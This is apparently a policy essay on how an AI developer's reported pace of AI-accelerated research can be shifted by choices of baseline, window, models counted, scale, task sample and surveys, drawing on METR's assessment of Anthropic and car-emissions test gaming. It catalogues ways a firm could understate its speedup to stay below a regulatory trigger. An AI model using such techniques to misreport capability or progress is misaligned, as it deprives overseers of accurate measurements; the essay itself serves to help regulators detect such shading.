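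The bank study can't separate sincere but motivated mistakes from deliberate shading. Both would cluster in the quarters after a bank's capital falls, when a lower risk figure is most welcome. Begley and colleagues argue that innocent mistakes should not cluster there, but that is right only for random ones. A French employer who declares exactly 49 workers while paying 56 is harder to excuse as sincerely mistaken.

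A bigger penalty does little about sincere bias, because people who think they have made the right choice don't expect to be punished for it. In the worked example, raising the $100 million won't change their behaviour much. A tighter method can change it, because a team has fewer chances to talk itself into favourable choices when those choices are fixed in advance.

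## Fixing the baseline, the measurement window and the models counted

Calculating a pace multiple from a series of model scores requires choosing an earlier period for comparison, the length of the current period, which models count, the date assigned to each, a scale, and the share of any speedup to credit to AI. A firm that makes these choices after seeing its scores can use each one to shift the multiple slightly in its favor.

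Take an invented firm whose best model scored as follows:

| Date | Score |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | 100 |
| January 2024 | 107 |
| January 2025 | 121 |
| July 2025 | 128 |
| January 2026 | 142 |

The earlier period runs from January 2023 to January 2025. The score rose by 21 points in those two years, an average of 10.5 a year, with 14 of the points in the faster year. Over the next twelve months it rose by another 21 points. Of these, 14 came in the last six months, a rate of 28 points a year.

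| | Baseline 10.5 (average) | Baseline 14 (fastest year) |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace 21 (last twelve months) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Current pace 28 (last six months) | 2.7 | 2.0 |

All four multiples come from the same five scores. The lowest, 1.5, is an average of six months with no speedup and six months at 2x. In the first half of 2025 the pace was 14 points a year, no faster than in 2024, and in the second half it doubled.

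### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The closest real case is Anthropic, where an outside group has seen the internal records behind the number. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work the nonprofit's staff did between 12 August and 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what its staff saw, which includes scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, headcount, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. It also redacted the public version, removing most of the evidence METR found most informative but keeping the benchmark analysis.

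That analysis splits Anthropic's history at October 2025 and uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. It also relies on one assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is spread. Under other assumptions the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

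METR's staff also made an overall judgement that drew on both the benchmarks and the redacted evidence. Most of those who worked on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team disagreed, and METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR didn't present this range as a confidence interval, although Mowshowitz's summary calls it one.

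| Range around METR's estimate | What it reflects |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Different assumptions about task difficulty |
| 1.3 to 3 | The team's judgement of all the evidence |

Every range includes 2, so to settle Anthropic's case, a rule with a trigger of 2 would have had to specify which estimate counts, not just ask for a careful one. A firm could shade its number by picking one of the alternative assumptions about difficulty, and truthfully say that the fit was about as good.

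There is some reason to trust the direction of METR's finding. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR says a marked speedup would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends partly on growth in computing power. Its staff therefore had less reason than most to look for a high number, though they relied on scores from Anthropic and didn't try the unreleased models themselves.

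### The earlier period

People describe METR's comparison period in three ways. METR's overall judgement refers to March 2024 to October 2025. An Associated Press story on NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, quotes METR as finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, compares the past year with "the previous twelve months" in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

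These descriptions all give the same multiple if Anthropic's models improved at a steady rate throughout the earlier period, but not if the rate varied. In the invented series, comparing 2025 with the previous two years gives 2.0, while comparing it with the previous twelve months gives 1.5.

METR lists an unusually slow stretch at Anthropic from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than the one METR measured, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

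In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread running since 2024, the pseudonymous writer suggests why that stretch might have been slow. On the public version of the index, the best score in the industry began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models didn't show a similar acceleration until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So Anthropic's could have come from the same change in training methods, made a year later.

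This is a serious rival explanation, though nostalgebraist admits that the data are sparse and noisy. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Much of its evidence for the second claim is redacted, so outsiders can't check how well it counters nostalgebraist's explanation.

A firm that is catching up with a rival looks as if it is accelerating when it is compared only with its own past. A regulator could ask for a second baseline, the pace of the best models from any company over the same period. The firm catching up would have a high multiple against its own past pace and a much lower one against the industry's.

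Anthropic's own threshold partly addresses this problem because its baseline is the fastest pace the company sustained without much help from AI. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the early-warning threshold. But METR's multiple of 1.9 compares the past year with growth over the whole earlier period. If Anthropic had a faster stretch within that period, the multiple against that stretch would be lower. Cotra's conclusion is easier to defend on the ground that the threshold also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects.

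### Raising the starting point

One score can matter more than the others if it both ends the earlier period and starts the current one, as the January 2025 score does in the invented series. Suppose the firm retests that model with better prompts and software, and its score rises from 121 to 123. The average baseline rises from 10.5 to 11.5 points a year and the current pace falls from 21 to 19, so the multiple drops from 2.0 to 1.65. Measured against the fastest year instead of the average, it drops from 1.5 to about 1.2.

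Retesting is fair if the firm does it for every model, but a firm that retests only the January 2025 model hides part of its speedup without changing its newest results.

European carmakers had a similar opportunity when the European Union replaced its emissions test. The EU was going to define its later targets as percentage cuts from a starting level measured on the new test, so higher reported emissions at the start would make the later targets easier to meet. In July 2018 the European Commission reported that carmakers were declaring carbon dioxide figures about 4.5% higher on average than those measured in testing, and up to 13% higher in some cases.

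The planned target for 2025 was a 15% cut. If a maker's cars really emit 100 grams per kilometre, the target should be 85. If the maker declares 104.5 instead, the target becomes 88.8, which requires a real cut of only about 11%. If it declares 113, the target becomes 96, and the required cut falls to 4%.

A carmaker might declare a slightly high figure out of caution, in case later cars test worse, so a gap between declared and measured figures doesn't prove intent. EU lawmakers didn't have to settle that question, because they calculated the starting level from the measured figures, and makers then gained nothing by declaring high. A regulator of AI developers could likewise take the earlier scores from test logs, recompute them once for all models, and write the baseline into the rule as a number.

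### The length of the current window

A long measurement window is slow to register a speedup. If a firm's pace suddenly doubles and stays doubled, a twelve-month window shows a multiple of 1.5 after six months and reaches 2.0 only after a full year. A six-month window reaches 2.0 after six months. A firm that chooses a long window can therefore delay the trigger by months while its research runs at twice the old speed.

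But a short window is noisier. Suppose each score could be off by about 1.5 points either way. The gain between two scores could then be off by about 2.1 points, since the errors sometimes cancel. With a baseline of 14 points a year, a multiple measured over twelve months would be uncertain by 0.15. Over six months the uncertainty would be 0.3, because converting the gain to a yearly rate doubles the error. A firm that measures every month would therefore have more low results to choose from if it used the shorter window.

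The window also determines whether a sudden jump looks like a faster pace. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it reported that a line fitted through eight of its frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rose about 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above that line, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced earlier, was about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months of progress at that rate.

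*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggests that it may be temporary. The analysis cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus ones. If Anthropic used more computing power for Mythos Preview than its usual trend implied, later models might return to a slower pace.

A firm that has been gaining 14 points a year might get a one-time jump of 6 points from a much larger model, then carry on at 21 points a year. Measured from end to end, its first year after the change brings 27 points, or 1.9 times the earlier rate. Without the jump, the multiple is 1.5.

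The forum commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried this on METR's chart, allowing a jump at Mythos, and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Researchers might need time to learn to use a new model, so dprkay also tried starting the faster period ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, and got 1.69. These fits deserve less weight than METR's, because dprkay had an AI model redraw a published chart and couldn't see the records behind it. They still show that a reasonable person can get from 1.9 to about 1.65 without disputing any scores.

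Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible to METR than a one-time jump. The refits don't contradict this, since dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit. The disagreement is about how steep the trend has been since. Dprkay guesses that the pace is now about double, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. In that case a twelve-month window would understate the current speed, even though the jump inflates the window's figure.

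Whether to count a jump depends on what the regulator wants to detect. If new dangers come from capability, a jump is as risky as a steady climb of the same size, and the rule should count it. If the regulator is worried that AI is speeding up AI research, the rate of progress after the jump is more informative, because a firm can't keep making sudden increases in model size.

### Which models count, and from what date

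An outsider who looks only at released models sees a different history from someone who can also count unreleased ones. The Indian Express reports that METR's assessment included three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022. Including a model that old could change the estimate of the earlier pace, if the comparison period reaches back far enough.

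thezvi writes that with public models only, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old rate. The additional internal models make that argument hard to maintain. He quotes Peter Wildeford's stronger claim that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are counted. nostalgebraist disagrees and finds the late-2025 break in the trend in the ordinary public index. Both could be partly right, because there may be enough public scores to show a change in late 2025 but too few to show that the faster pace has lasted.

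Anthropic's published speedup estimates rose over the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speedup of 1.5x or more in its late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a system card is a report on a new model's abilities and risks), and about 1.7x in the card for a Haiku model, one of its smaller models. METR's 1.9x estimate followed in November, and Mowshowitz attributes the increase from 1.7x to 1.9x to the additional internal models.

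This sequence is weaker evidence of a rising pace than it looks. "At least 1.5" is a floor and "about 1.7" is a central estimate, so both could describe the same belief. The last step mostly reflects which models METR counted. Measuring how much the pace changed would require recomputing the estimate for each date with one method and one rule for which models count. The sequence doesn't look much like bunching either, because the figure closest to 2 came from METR, not Anthropic.

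In the invented series, suppose the firm never releases its January 2026 model. Its best public score at the end of the year would be 128, a gain of 7 points. If only released models counted, the multiple would be 0.5 against the fastest-year baseline, and the firm would seem to have slowed down even though its internal pace had increased.

The choice of dates can also lower the measured speedup, even when every model counts. Suppose a firm released its January 2025 model as soon as it was ready, but staff could use the last model in January 2026 and customers got it in April. The 21 points took twelve months by staff access and fifteen by release date. Using release dates lowers the pace to 16.8 points a year, and the multiple against 14 from 1.5 to 1.2. If the firm had held both models back for three months, the choice of date would have made no difference. Measuring by release date therefore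 understates a speedup when a firm starts holding its models back for longer than it used to.

The date when most employees could first use a model is a better choice, and Brinsa calls it one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment. It puts released and unreleased models on one timeline, and it is also when a model can start helping with the next one. A firm could still game this date by giving a new model to just under half its staff, so a rule might instead use the first day any research team relied on the model.

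The slope also depends on whether weaker models count. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of its slope calculation because Mythos Preview, which came earlier, had scored higher. That is sensible for a measure of the frontier. If every model counted equally, a firm could lower its slope by finishing a few small, cheap models near the end of the window.

Counting a single family of models is no safer. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the others rose 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Any multiple calculated from the first slope would be 20% to 29% higher than one from the second. dprkay points out that the two slopes can't both continue for long, because the lines would cross. The smaller models may have been catching up because Anthropic trained them on the output of the larger ones.

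Unfinished versions also complicate the count. Two of the internal models in METR's chart share dates with public models, and dprkay takes them to be other versions of the same underlying models. They differ from the public versions by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. A difference that small has little effect on a measurement over a year, but it matters more over a short window if the firm can choose the best version at the start and an ordinary one at the end.

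### The scale

AI capability has no natural unit like the kilometre that a speed limit relies on, so whether progress is "twice as fast" depends on how the scale spaces easy and hard tasks.

An index like Epoch's estimates a difficulty for the tasks and an ability for each model, and the gap between the two predicts how often the model succeeds. The results alone don't determine how far apart to place the hardest tasks, so the analyst has to assume how difficulty is spread. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing this assumption.

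Suppose a different assumption increases the spacing between the tasks that only the newest models can solve by 20%. In the invented series, the 14 points gained in the last six months become 16.8, and the multiple against the fastest year rises from 2.0 to 2.4. If the assumption instead reduces the spacing by 20%, the gain is 11.2 points and the multiple is 1.6, even though the models solved the same tasks.

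The measured speedup also depends on whether improvement is counted as an absolute or a proportional gain. Suppose a firm measures its models by the longest task they can usually complete, and that length rises from 2 hours to 8 in one year and to 32 in the next. The models gained 6 hours in the first year and 24 in the second, which looks like a fourfold speedup. But the length quadrupled both times, so on a logarithmic scale the pace didn't change. If the threshold were defined only as "twice the rate of improvement", the firm could report either 4x or 1x.

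Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, such as a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, to each of four measures of AI capability, then checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. A firm free to choose its measure might therefore find one with no clear acceleration even when most show it.

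A firm near a trigger that builds its own version of an index could also make its recent progress look slower by adding benchmarks on which its newest models do badly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, so that its own scores come out higher than Epoch's would. This would have the opposite effect, making recent progress look faster.

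METR thinks AECI could overstate or understate AI progress. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers a program can check, and AI may be improving faster on those than on open-ended work. AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effect. A regulator can't remove this doubt by choosing a different index, but it can stop the firm from switching indexes when the number becomes inconvenient.

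### Crediting part of the speedup to AI

Some rules would count only the acceleration that AI causes. METR judges that AI causes most of Anthropic's acceleration today, and Brinsa gives the team's subjective estimate as roughly 80%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring could be another factor. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment, dprkay counts two who mention hiring, one of whom considers it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted except for the label "non-AI factor". Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

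Suppose the 80% is right and the total multiple is 1.9. The pace has risen by 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so the AI-caused multiple is 1.72. This is one of at least three ways to do the calculation.

| Method | Calculation | AI-caused multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Credit AI with 80% of the added pace | 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 | 1.72 |
| Credit AI with 80% of the rise on a logarithmic scale | 1.9 to the power 0.8 | 1.67 |
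| Divide the pace by what it would be without AI | 1.9 ÷ 1.18 | 1.61 |

In the last row, other causes account for the remaining 20% of the rise, or 0.18. Without AI the firm would run at 1.18 times its old pace, and with AI it runs at 1.9 times. This method measures how much faster AI makes research now, and it gives the lowest number.

The differences grow near the trigger. With an 80% share, the AI-caused multiple reaches 2 when the total is 2.25 by the first method, about 2.4 by the second and about 2.7 by the third. A firm with a total of 2.3 could be above the trigger or well below it, depending on a formula that most readers of its report would never look at.

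The share of the rise credited to AI is a judgement, so a firm could understate it to report a smaller speedup. If it credited AI with 55% of the rise to 1.9, still a majority, the first method would give 1.5. A firm can always find a plausible alternative cause, because it has also hired people, bought chips and changed its training methods.

Cotra checks whether a claimed share makes sense by working back from the overall pace of progress to how much AI must be speeding up researchers. If training compute and better software used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to run three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra's figure is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

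If research output grows with the square root of labour, as in the earlier coding example, speeding up software progress 2 to 3 times takes a 4 to 9 times speedup in labour. Cotra thinks the figure today may be around 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times in informal polls, but METR treats those polls as very loose evidence.

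The square rule depends on a simple model of research that may be wrong, so it should not set a trigger, but it can help check whether a firm's figures are consistent. If a firm reports that AI has doubled its pace while its researchers work only 1.5 times as fast, either one figure is wrong or something other than AI caused much of the speedup. A firm that credits hiring with most of its speedup should have a payroll that grew much faster than before.

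A rule can avoid disputes over what caused a speedup by using the total multiple, but it would then catch some firms that have merely bought more chips. That does little harm if the rule only triggers an audit, and the auditor can look into the causes. Before forcing a pause, a regulator would probably want evidence that AI is responsible, and the firm holds most of that evidence.

### What a rule should fix, and signs of a late choice

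| Choice | What the rule can state | Sign that the firm chose late |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | Its dates, whether to use the average or the fastest stretch, and the resulting pace as a number | The period starts or ends just where the multiple is lowest, or its dates differ between documents |
| Current window | Twelve months to a set date, with a six-month figure beside it | The length changes between reports |
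| Jumps | Whether a one-time jump counts towards the pace | The firm treats its best model as an exception only after scoring it |
| Models | Every model that beats the firm's previous best, released or not | A strong model gets its first score just after the reporting date |
| Dates | The first day on which a research team relied on the model | Dates switch from staff access to public release |
| Scale | The index version, its tasks and the assumption about difficulty | Old models' scores change without a general retest |
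| AI's share | Whether to subtract other causes, and by which formula | AI's share falls as the total passes the trigger |

A firm can have a good reason to change its method late. If it never replaced the benchmarks its models had mastered, it would eventually report that the models had stopped improving. When the method has to change, the firm can calculate the multiple for the same period using both the old and new methods. If the old one gives 2.1 and the new one gives 1.8, the regulator at least knows that the change moved the firm below the threshold, and can use the higher number until someone outside the firm has reviewed the reason for the change.

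The direction of changes to a firm's method is also informative, though a single correction that lowers the reported speedup means little. If a firm makes four unrelated changes over several reports, each as likely to raise the speedup as to lower it, all four would lower it by chance only one time in 16.

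## Fixing the tasks and the people sampled

A rule could use task uplift instead of the pace of capability progress. That avoids arguments over old baselines and benchmark scales, because a firm can time the same kind of work with and without AI in the same month. But no firm can time everything its researchers do, so it has to choose which tasks and people to sample, and that choice can change the measured speedup as much as a better model would.

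### How the task mix changes the multiple

The researcher in the earlier example spends 40% of the week coding and does only that part five times faster with AI, so her true multiple is 1.47. If the firm times a sample in which coding makes up 70% of the hours, the sample takes 44 hours instead of 100, and the multiple is 2.27. A sample can overrepresent coding by accident, because coding tasks have a clear start and finish, which makes them easy to time.

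A firm that wants a low figure would oversample the tasks that AI speeds up least. If coding makes up only 20% of the sample, the speedup multiple is 1.19. The firm could justify sampling more planning meetings, paper reading and hardware troubleshooting because researchers do all of these.

When the true speedup is near a trigger, a small change in the mix of sampled tasks can be enough to move the reported figure below it. Suppose AI later speeds up coding (40% of hours) tenfold and data analysis (30%) fourfold, and leaves the remaining 30% unchanged. The true speedup is 2.41. A sample with 30% coding, 25% analysis and 45% other work gives 1.84, which is below a trigger of 2.

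The firm also has to combine the task results into one number. Here are five ways to do it for the original researcher, whose coding now takes only 8 of every 68 hours, or 12%:

| Method | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Total hours without AI ÷ total hours with AI | 1.47 |
| Plain average of the task multiples, with coding at its old 40% share | 2.6 |
| Plain average of the task multiples, with coding at its new 12% share | 1.47 |
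| Total-hours method, but with 12% entered as coding's old share | 1.10 |
| Median task, if tasks are equally long by hand | 1.0 |

The median is 1.0 because more than half of the work gets no speedup from AI. The 1.10 figure is wrong because the firm put current hours into a formula meant for hours from before AI, although using up-to-date time records looks careful. The error grows as AI reduces the time that coding takes.

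### Old work and new work

The 2.6 in the table can be correct if the researcher spends the time she saves on more coding. Suppose she still codes for 40 hours out of every 100 and now gets five times as much code. Without AI, the same output would have taken 260 hours, with 200 for coding and 60 for everything else. So her current work would have taken 2.6 times as long without AI, while she could do her old work 1.47 times as fast with it.

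Neither figure measures how much more her work is worth, because the extra code is probably less useful than the code she would have written anyway. The Cobb-Douglas formula, common in economics, assumes that each input adds less as a researcher gets more of it, and it gives 5 to the power 0.4, or 1.9. Someone who wants to stay under 2 therefore has two respectable figures to choose from.

METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about speed and value between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the medians for three questions about value were 1.4 to 2. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time to build but doesn't matter much to the project. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys have their current tasks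 in mind, and so overestimate.

Value is the better target for a rule about research speed, but it is harder to judge, and METR concedes that respondents find it more opaque. A firm could exploit this by switching from speed questions to value questions just as its speed figure passed the trigger, which would improve the measure but also lower the number.

### Counting code instead of timing tasks

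A firm can estimate its speedup from how much its staff produce, without timing anyone. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas production function gives a speedup of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

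This estimate hardly depends on whether extra code can replace other kinds of work. If it can't, researchers spend less time coding, so each hour of coding must have become about 23 times as productive, in Kwa's model, to yield 8 times the code. If it can, they code for most of the day and each hour is only about 5 times as productive. The researcher's overall multiple is 2.75 in one case and 2.91 in the other.

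It depends much more on the share of time that coding used to take. Kwa uses 50% because that is roughly the median of what people tell him is reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. The same formula gives 2.3 with 40% and 1.87 with 30%.

AI-written code may also be longer than it needs to be. In METR's first trial, developers with results in both conditions wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the padding factor is 1.83, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold. When Kwa also allows for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, the multiple falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. A firm with a trigger at 2 could report a number above or below it by choosing the padding factor, which comes from only ten developers using old tools.

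Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and he notes that only an AI model has checked his mathematics. Still, a regulator can easily ask for the code count, and a firm that reports 1.2 from timed tasks while its staff merge 8 times as much code would need to explain the difference.

### Developers who won't work without AI

The usual remedy for hand-picked samples is a randomised trial. Developers list the tasks they plan to do, and a random draw decides which ones they may use AI for. Neither the firm nor the developers can then put the easy tasks in one group.

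METR published the best-known trial of this kind in July 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints its summary. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

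The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so that result is weak evidence about current tools. It is still useful evidence that skilled people can be wrong about their own speed, and even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.2 times, and the new ones took 4% less. Both results were uncertain enough to be consistent with no speedup.

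METR doesn't trust these figures, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. More developers declined to take part, since they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people refuse.

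Holding back a few tasks can hide a speedup entirely. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, nine of which take 4 hours with or without AI, while the last takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Together they take 56 hours by hand and 38 with AI, a speedup of about 1.5 times. If the developer holds back the last task, the trial finds no speedup, even though the random draw was done correctly.

METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, and notes that the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the trial may have lost the most active AI users, whom a regulator would most want to know about. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) calls this trial method "now unreliable".

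An AI company that copied the design with volunteers from its own staff would underestimate its speedup, even though it had used a method scientists respect and done nothing wrong. The underestimate would grow as the company's tools improved. A rule that only requires a randomised trial would therefore suit a firm that wants a low multiple.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and randomly assigning each person to work with or without AI on all their tasks. Assigning people this way would stop them from holding back tasks but would deter even more developers from taking part. Unlike METR, a company can instruct its employees to take part. That would take research time, and the company would also have to choose the employees at random, because otherwise it could pick only those whom AI helps least.

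### What counts as working without AI

Almost nobody at an AI company still works without AI, so the firm has to create the no-AI comparison itself, and how it does so can raise or lower the reported speedup.

Suppose "without AI" means "without our newest model", and the older model already made coding three times faster. The researcher then takes about 73 hours with the old model and 68 with the new one, a multiple of 1.08. The firm can argue that nobody would go back to writing code by hand, which is probably true. But if it updates the comparison model every year, the reported multiple could stay close to 1 however fast research becomes.

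Taking AI away from people who have relied on it for two years can instead raise the reported speedup. They are out of practice, and their code may be hard to work on without AI. One developer in METR's follow-up compared doing too much by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

If a firm counts only finished tasks, it can also make working without AI look faster than it is, because the hardest tasks can drop out of the no-AI side. In the follow-up, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

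### When the clock stops

AI-written code can pass a project's automated tests and still need changes before a colleague will accept it. If timing stops when the tests pass, the measured time leaves out the checking and repair that a person does afterwards.

Suppose a piece of code takes 10 hours by hand. With AI it takes 2 hours to produce, 2 hours to check and 1 hour to fix. The coding multiple is 5 if the clock stops at the first version and 2 if it stops when a colleague accepts the work. Across the researcher's whole week, the multiple is 1.47 or 1.25. The later stopping point is right, provided the firm also counts the time people spend reviewing code written by hand. A firm that wants a low number could count review time only for the AI-written code.

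Waiting time is a bigger problem now that agents work alone for hours. Suppose a task that takes 4 hours without AI takes half an hour of instructions and checking with it, plus 3 hours in which the agent runs and the person does something else. The multiple is 8 if the firm counts only the person's own time, and 1.14 if it counts from start to finish. Because of this kind of waiting, some developers in METR's follow-up found it hard to say how long they had spent on a task.

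The time a person spends working on a task is usually a better measure of research speed than elapsed time, because people do other work while they wait. But elapsed time matters when the next step depends on the result. A rule could require both figures and specify which one the trigger uses.

### Staff surveys and polls

Asking staff takes much less work than timing them, and Anthropic has done so repeatedly. According to METR's survey report, fewer than 20 people answered the surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 130 answered a Slack poll for Mythos. Kwa puts the median self-reported gain in output at 4x in March 2026.

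The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that by the autumn, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The average comes from informal Slack polls and interviews that METR used in its November assessment.

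Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the polls little weight because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as a company-wide speedup. thezvi quotes METR as finding the surveys and interviews "consistent with" a doubled pace but hard to interpret.

People who use the most capable internal model are not a random sample of staff. They may have access to it because their work suits it, and people who gain a lot from a tool have more reason to answer a poll about it. A few enthusiasts can also pull up an average. Suppose ten people answer 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8, 30 and 60. The average is 12 and the median is 3.5, and a firm could report either. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the real answers look like this.

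METR's survey shows how much the choice of people matters. Respondents who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger gains. METR's staff reported the smallest, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

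It isn't clear whether these answers represent technical workers in general, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. But surveys probably overstate the speedup more often than they understate it, so a firm that wants a low number can cite METR to justify leaving them out. It would be better to keep the surveys and ask the same people the same questions every time. Even if everyone overstates by half, a rise in the median from 4 to 8 would be informative. METR also recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may give more grounded answers than people judging their own work.

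### The sixteen-person survey

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. By then the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of its ability to automate research, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could give was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%.

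The survey's wording may also have nudged people's answers. Anthropic told employees the survey was one of its main inputs on whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher safety level in its policy. It put the key question in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR rated the effects of this framing and of the small sample as minor.

Five of the 16 initially chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review to Anthropic counting this as a no.

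METR found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. If two people overstated the risk because they misread the question and two understated it for the same reason, this procedure would correct only the first two. Contacting all 16, or a random few, would have treated both kinds of mistake alike.

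METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating research in a dangerous field. But METR thinks the survey's method could not have established that conclusion. The survey is also weak evidence about speed, since AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could replace a researcher.

### The R&D Automation Index

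Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads, rather than asking employees how fast they feel. The estimate for August 2026 was 26%. Anthropic says in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make the ratings.

The 26% share of work does not by itself determine the speedup. If it covers hours people would otherwise have worked, and they now spend no time on that part, they need 74 hours for what used to take 100, a speedup of 1.35 times. The speedup is smaller if much of the 26% is work nobody would have done by hand, and larger if Claude also helps with the other 74%.

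The rater matters because "leads" calls for judgement. Suppose Anthropic switches to a newer Claude model for the ratings, and the new model applies a stricter standard for "leads". The share could fall from 26% to 22% even though nobody works any differently. Anthropic could test for this by having the new model rate the old work again, and by asking people to rate a random sample of the work without telling them its date. A firm trying to hide automation would hardly have published a jump to 26%, but no penalty depends on the index now, and the published figures could look different if one did.

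### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

A sample that represents real use when a rule starts can stop doing so later. The European Union used to measure new cars' fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions on rollers in a warm laboratory, for about 20 minutes, at a low average speed and with the air conditioning off. In its *From Laboratory to Road* reports, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, compared the official figures with drivers' actual fuel use.

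It found that new cars' real emissions were about 8% above the official figure in 2001 and about 39% above it in 2017. Official average emissions fell 30% over those years, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. With the gap added back, they fell only 10%, from about 184 to 165 grams.

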